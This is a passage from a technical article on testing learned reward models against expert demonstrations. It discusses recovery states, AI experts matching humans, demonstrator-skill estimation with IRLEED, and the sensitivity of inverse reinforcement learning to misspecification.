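Experts rarely get into difficulty, so their demonstrations rarely show how to recover from it. If an expert driver skids in one trip out of a thousand, there is only an 18% chance that 200 recorded trips include a skid. An agent that skids in 5% of its trips needs a reward model that can score recoveries accurately, and the demonstrations probably won't test whether the model can do this.

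The choice of starting points can hide the same gap. Suppose 10% of a coding agent's real tasks begin with a damaged project, and the reward model scores good repair work 5 points too low. The reward model then undervalues good behaviour on real tasks by an average of 0.5 points, but the check will miss this error if all the demonstrations begin with working projects.

An expert who is available for questions can fill this gap. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite DAgger, a 2011 imitation method in which the expert says what to do in states that the learner has reached. It avoids the build-up of errors that occurs in plain copying, provided the expert can still recover from those states. To test a reward model in the same way, developers would stop the agent when it is in trouble, hand the task to the expert, and compare the expert's continuation with the agent's. The expert's continuation also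 shows how the reward model scores recovery from mistakes that only the agent makes.

### Where AI matches skilled people

As AI systems improve, it gets harder to find a human who is better than the agent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, describes models' abilities in AI research and development as growing rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results. Once an agent overtakes the available experts at a task, a positive score gap is normal even with a good reward model. A human demonstration can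 still expose an error on an individual task that the person handled better, but the average gap is weak evidence of a fault in the reward model.

People still do better than models on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check the answers to these tasks, so developers are more likely to rely on a learned reward model for them. Human demonstrations therefore remain most useful, at least for now, on the tasks where developers most need a reward model.

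### Human references against model outputs

Summarisation researchers ran into this problem early. In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Nisan Stiennon trained summarisation models on human feedback, and human judges preferred the models' summaries to the human-written references.

Later studies mostly agree. In *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics rated nine summaries of each of 48 documents, four by language models and five by people, without knowing who wrote which. The models' summaries typically scored higher. The ratings also varied by criterion, with GPT-4o scoring best of the four models for consistency with the source but worst for coherence and relevance.

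*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions edited by a language model. Readers favoured the edited versions for clarity by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They still preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases, and they disagreed strongly with one another about which version was more trustworthy and authentic.

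Human authorship is a poor test of quality, but none of this shows that models write better than experts. The references are often ordinary work by people who had no special reason to excel. Human judges usually preferred the human-written product descriptions discussed earlier to GPT-4's.

Developers can instead keep only the demonstrations that blind judges prefer to an ordinary answer to the same prompt. A demonstration that is only as good as the ordinary answer has a 50% chance of winning one judgement but a 12.5% chance of winning three independent ones. With 500 demonstrations and a true win rate well below half, selection may leave about a hundred, which is still enough for a useful confidence interval. The selected set is no longer a fair sample of the expert's work, so the gap applies only to prompts where the expert did well, which are the right prompts for finding undervaluation.

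### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Where there are several demonstrators of unknown quality, a statistical model can try to separate what they want from how well they do it. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose such a method, called IRLEED. It assumes that demonstrator i acts on a distorted reward, R + εᵢ, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to

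exp( βᵢ × Qᵢ(s, a) )

Here Qᵢ is the action's value under the distorted reward. The term εᵢ represents the person's biases, and a low βᵢ means the person chooses erratically. The method alternates between predicting how each demonstrator would behave under the current estimates and adjusting R, εᵢ and βᵢ to fit the recordings better. More consistent demonstrators have more influence on the estimate of R.

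Standard maximum-entropy IRL treats all the recordings as one expert's. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the resulting policy earns only the demonstrators' average reward. In a gridworld with five flawed demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than this standard method's. They also tested two simulated control tasks with three demonstrators each, comparing IRLEED with a newer IRL method called IQ. In this table, 1 is the reward of the best demonstrator:

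| Task | Demonstrators' flaws | Average demonstrator | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Noise and bias | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Balancing a pole | Bias only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Lunar lander | Noise and bias | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Lunar lander | Bias only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat even the best demonstrator in all four cases. But it had an advantage, because the simulated demonstrators' flaws took the form it assumes. A harder test used recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games. These were made from screenshots whose colours and timing differed from the simulator's. When Beliaev and Pedarsani added them to recordings of a trained agent, IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, while IQ scored 755 and 8,182. IRLEED's scores were 17% higher on average.

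Better play doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the reward, and Beliaev and Pedarsani don't claim it does. The recordings alone aren't enough to work out how much behaviour comes from the shared reward and how much from personal biases, so the practical version of IRLEED penalises large biases. It can correct for one person's biases, but not for a bias that everyone shares. If three programmers act as if testing were worth 3, 4 and 5 points, the shared estimate comes out near 4. If testing is really worth 4 but all three act as if it were worth 1, the estimate is 1.

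### How errors about the human carry over

Any method that infers a reward from behaviour assumes something about how people choose. Hong and colleagues asked whether a slightly wrong assumption leads to a slightly wrong reward, and found that the answer depends on the type of error.

Their negative result is that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of recordings, one can construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the assumed one in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the recordings, and real people are unlikely to differ from the assumed demonstrator in that way.

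Their positive result rules out such constructions by requiring the probability of each action to depend on the reward parameters in a smooth way (strong log-concavity, with a constant c). The average squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2 / c) × average KL divergence between the real and assumed human

Reducing the divergence to a quarter therefore halves the bound on the typical error. But the guarantee can be very loose. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the demonstrator is more short-sighted than assumed. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a real one of 0.85, this bound is about 27, which is far too large to be useful.

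The experiments were more encouraging. In gridworlds and the lunar lander, small divergences led to small errors for several simulated biases. With the ten human pilots, the inferred location of the pad became steadily more accurate as the assumed behaviour approached the pilots' real behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and measure error by the distance between parameters. A tiny reward function and its negative are very close by that measure, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use the STARC distance, which is zero only if two rewards rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount factor or model of the environment is even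 slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated. Misjudging how noisy the demonstrator is does no harm in their setting, provided the rest of the model is right.

Potential shaping explains the result about discounting. Suppose the demonstrator uses γ = 0.99 and the reward includes a potential of 1,000 for some state. The potential has no effect on the demonstrator's choices, so the recordings contain no evidence of it. But for an agent with γ = 0.98, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and a bonus of (0.99 − 0.98) × 1,000 = 10 remains each time the agent enters that state. The bonus can be arbitrarily large if potentials can, but it is at most 0.1 if the reward model allows no potential above 10.

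The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider the worst reward in an unrestricted set, while Hong and colleagues consider average errors for a few parameters that the data can determine. A neural network is closer to the unrestricted case, so a reward recovered from human demonstrations is weak evidence against a reward model unless independent evidence supports the recovered reward. The score gap avoids this difficulty because it requires no assumption about how the expert chooses.

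Another approach is to learn from examples how behaviour relates to goals. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour recorded in tasks with known rewards. The network predicts the reward directly from new behaviour, which may be clumsy or only hint at the goal. They prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, its predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. The experiments used simulated robots and simulated human errors.

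The method needs known rewards for training, but the tasks where people most need reward models don't have them. Developers can still use the idea on a small scale by giving their experts a few tasks that a program can score. If an expert's solutions average 92 points and the best known solutions average 97, the expert falls at least 5 points short of ideal on those tasks. Five points is then a reasonable first guess for the expert's shortfall on similar tasks that lack a scoring program.

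### Demonstrations from AI systems and from search

A stronger AI system can supply thousands of demonstrations cheaply. It often works with the same tools as the agent, so the agent is more likely to be able to do what it demonstrates. Whether its demonstrations can replace human ones depends on how the stronger system learned.

Suppose developers have corrected C's score in the three-option example, so that A, B and C score 5, 6 and 1. A human expert picks A, and the gap of 1 between A and B leads the developers to the problem. But if the stronger system learned from a reward model with the same fault, it picks B, just like the agent, even if it is far more capable. The check then has no demonstration of A to compare with the agent's choice, so the gap is zero and the judge sees no difference, although regret is still 4.

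Two reward models are likely to share faults when they use the same human comparisons, labelling instructions or starting network. If the stronger system's reward model shares 70% of the faults in the one under test, the stronger system's demonstrations can expose only the remaining 30% or so. More demonstrations from the same system don't raise that limit.

Developers can test for this bias by collecting a small set of paired human and AI demonstrations and comparing the reward model's scores. Human judges who don't know which demonstration is which should consider each pair equally good. If the AI demonstrations score, say, 1.5 points higher on average, the reward model is biased towards that system's way of working, and a small gap when that system is the expert is not reassuring. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so it is unclear how large the bias is in practice.

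Search can produce demonstrations that don't depend on any reward model if the results can be checked another way, such as with a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of a game. If a system solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one solution, which the checker can identify. Search can also start from a human demonstration and look for improvements, which give a better lower bound on how far the expert falls short of the ideal.

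If the search uses the reward model to choose among candidates, it will never pick a method the model undervalues, so the results are useless for this purpose. Independent checkers miss things too. A test suite accepts code that works but nobody can maintain, so a reward model that correctly gives such code a lower score would show a positive gap whenever the agent writes cleaner code. People would still have to judge which of the two programs is better.
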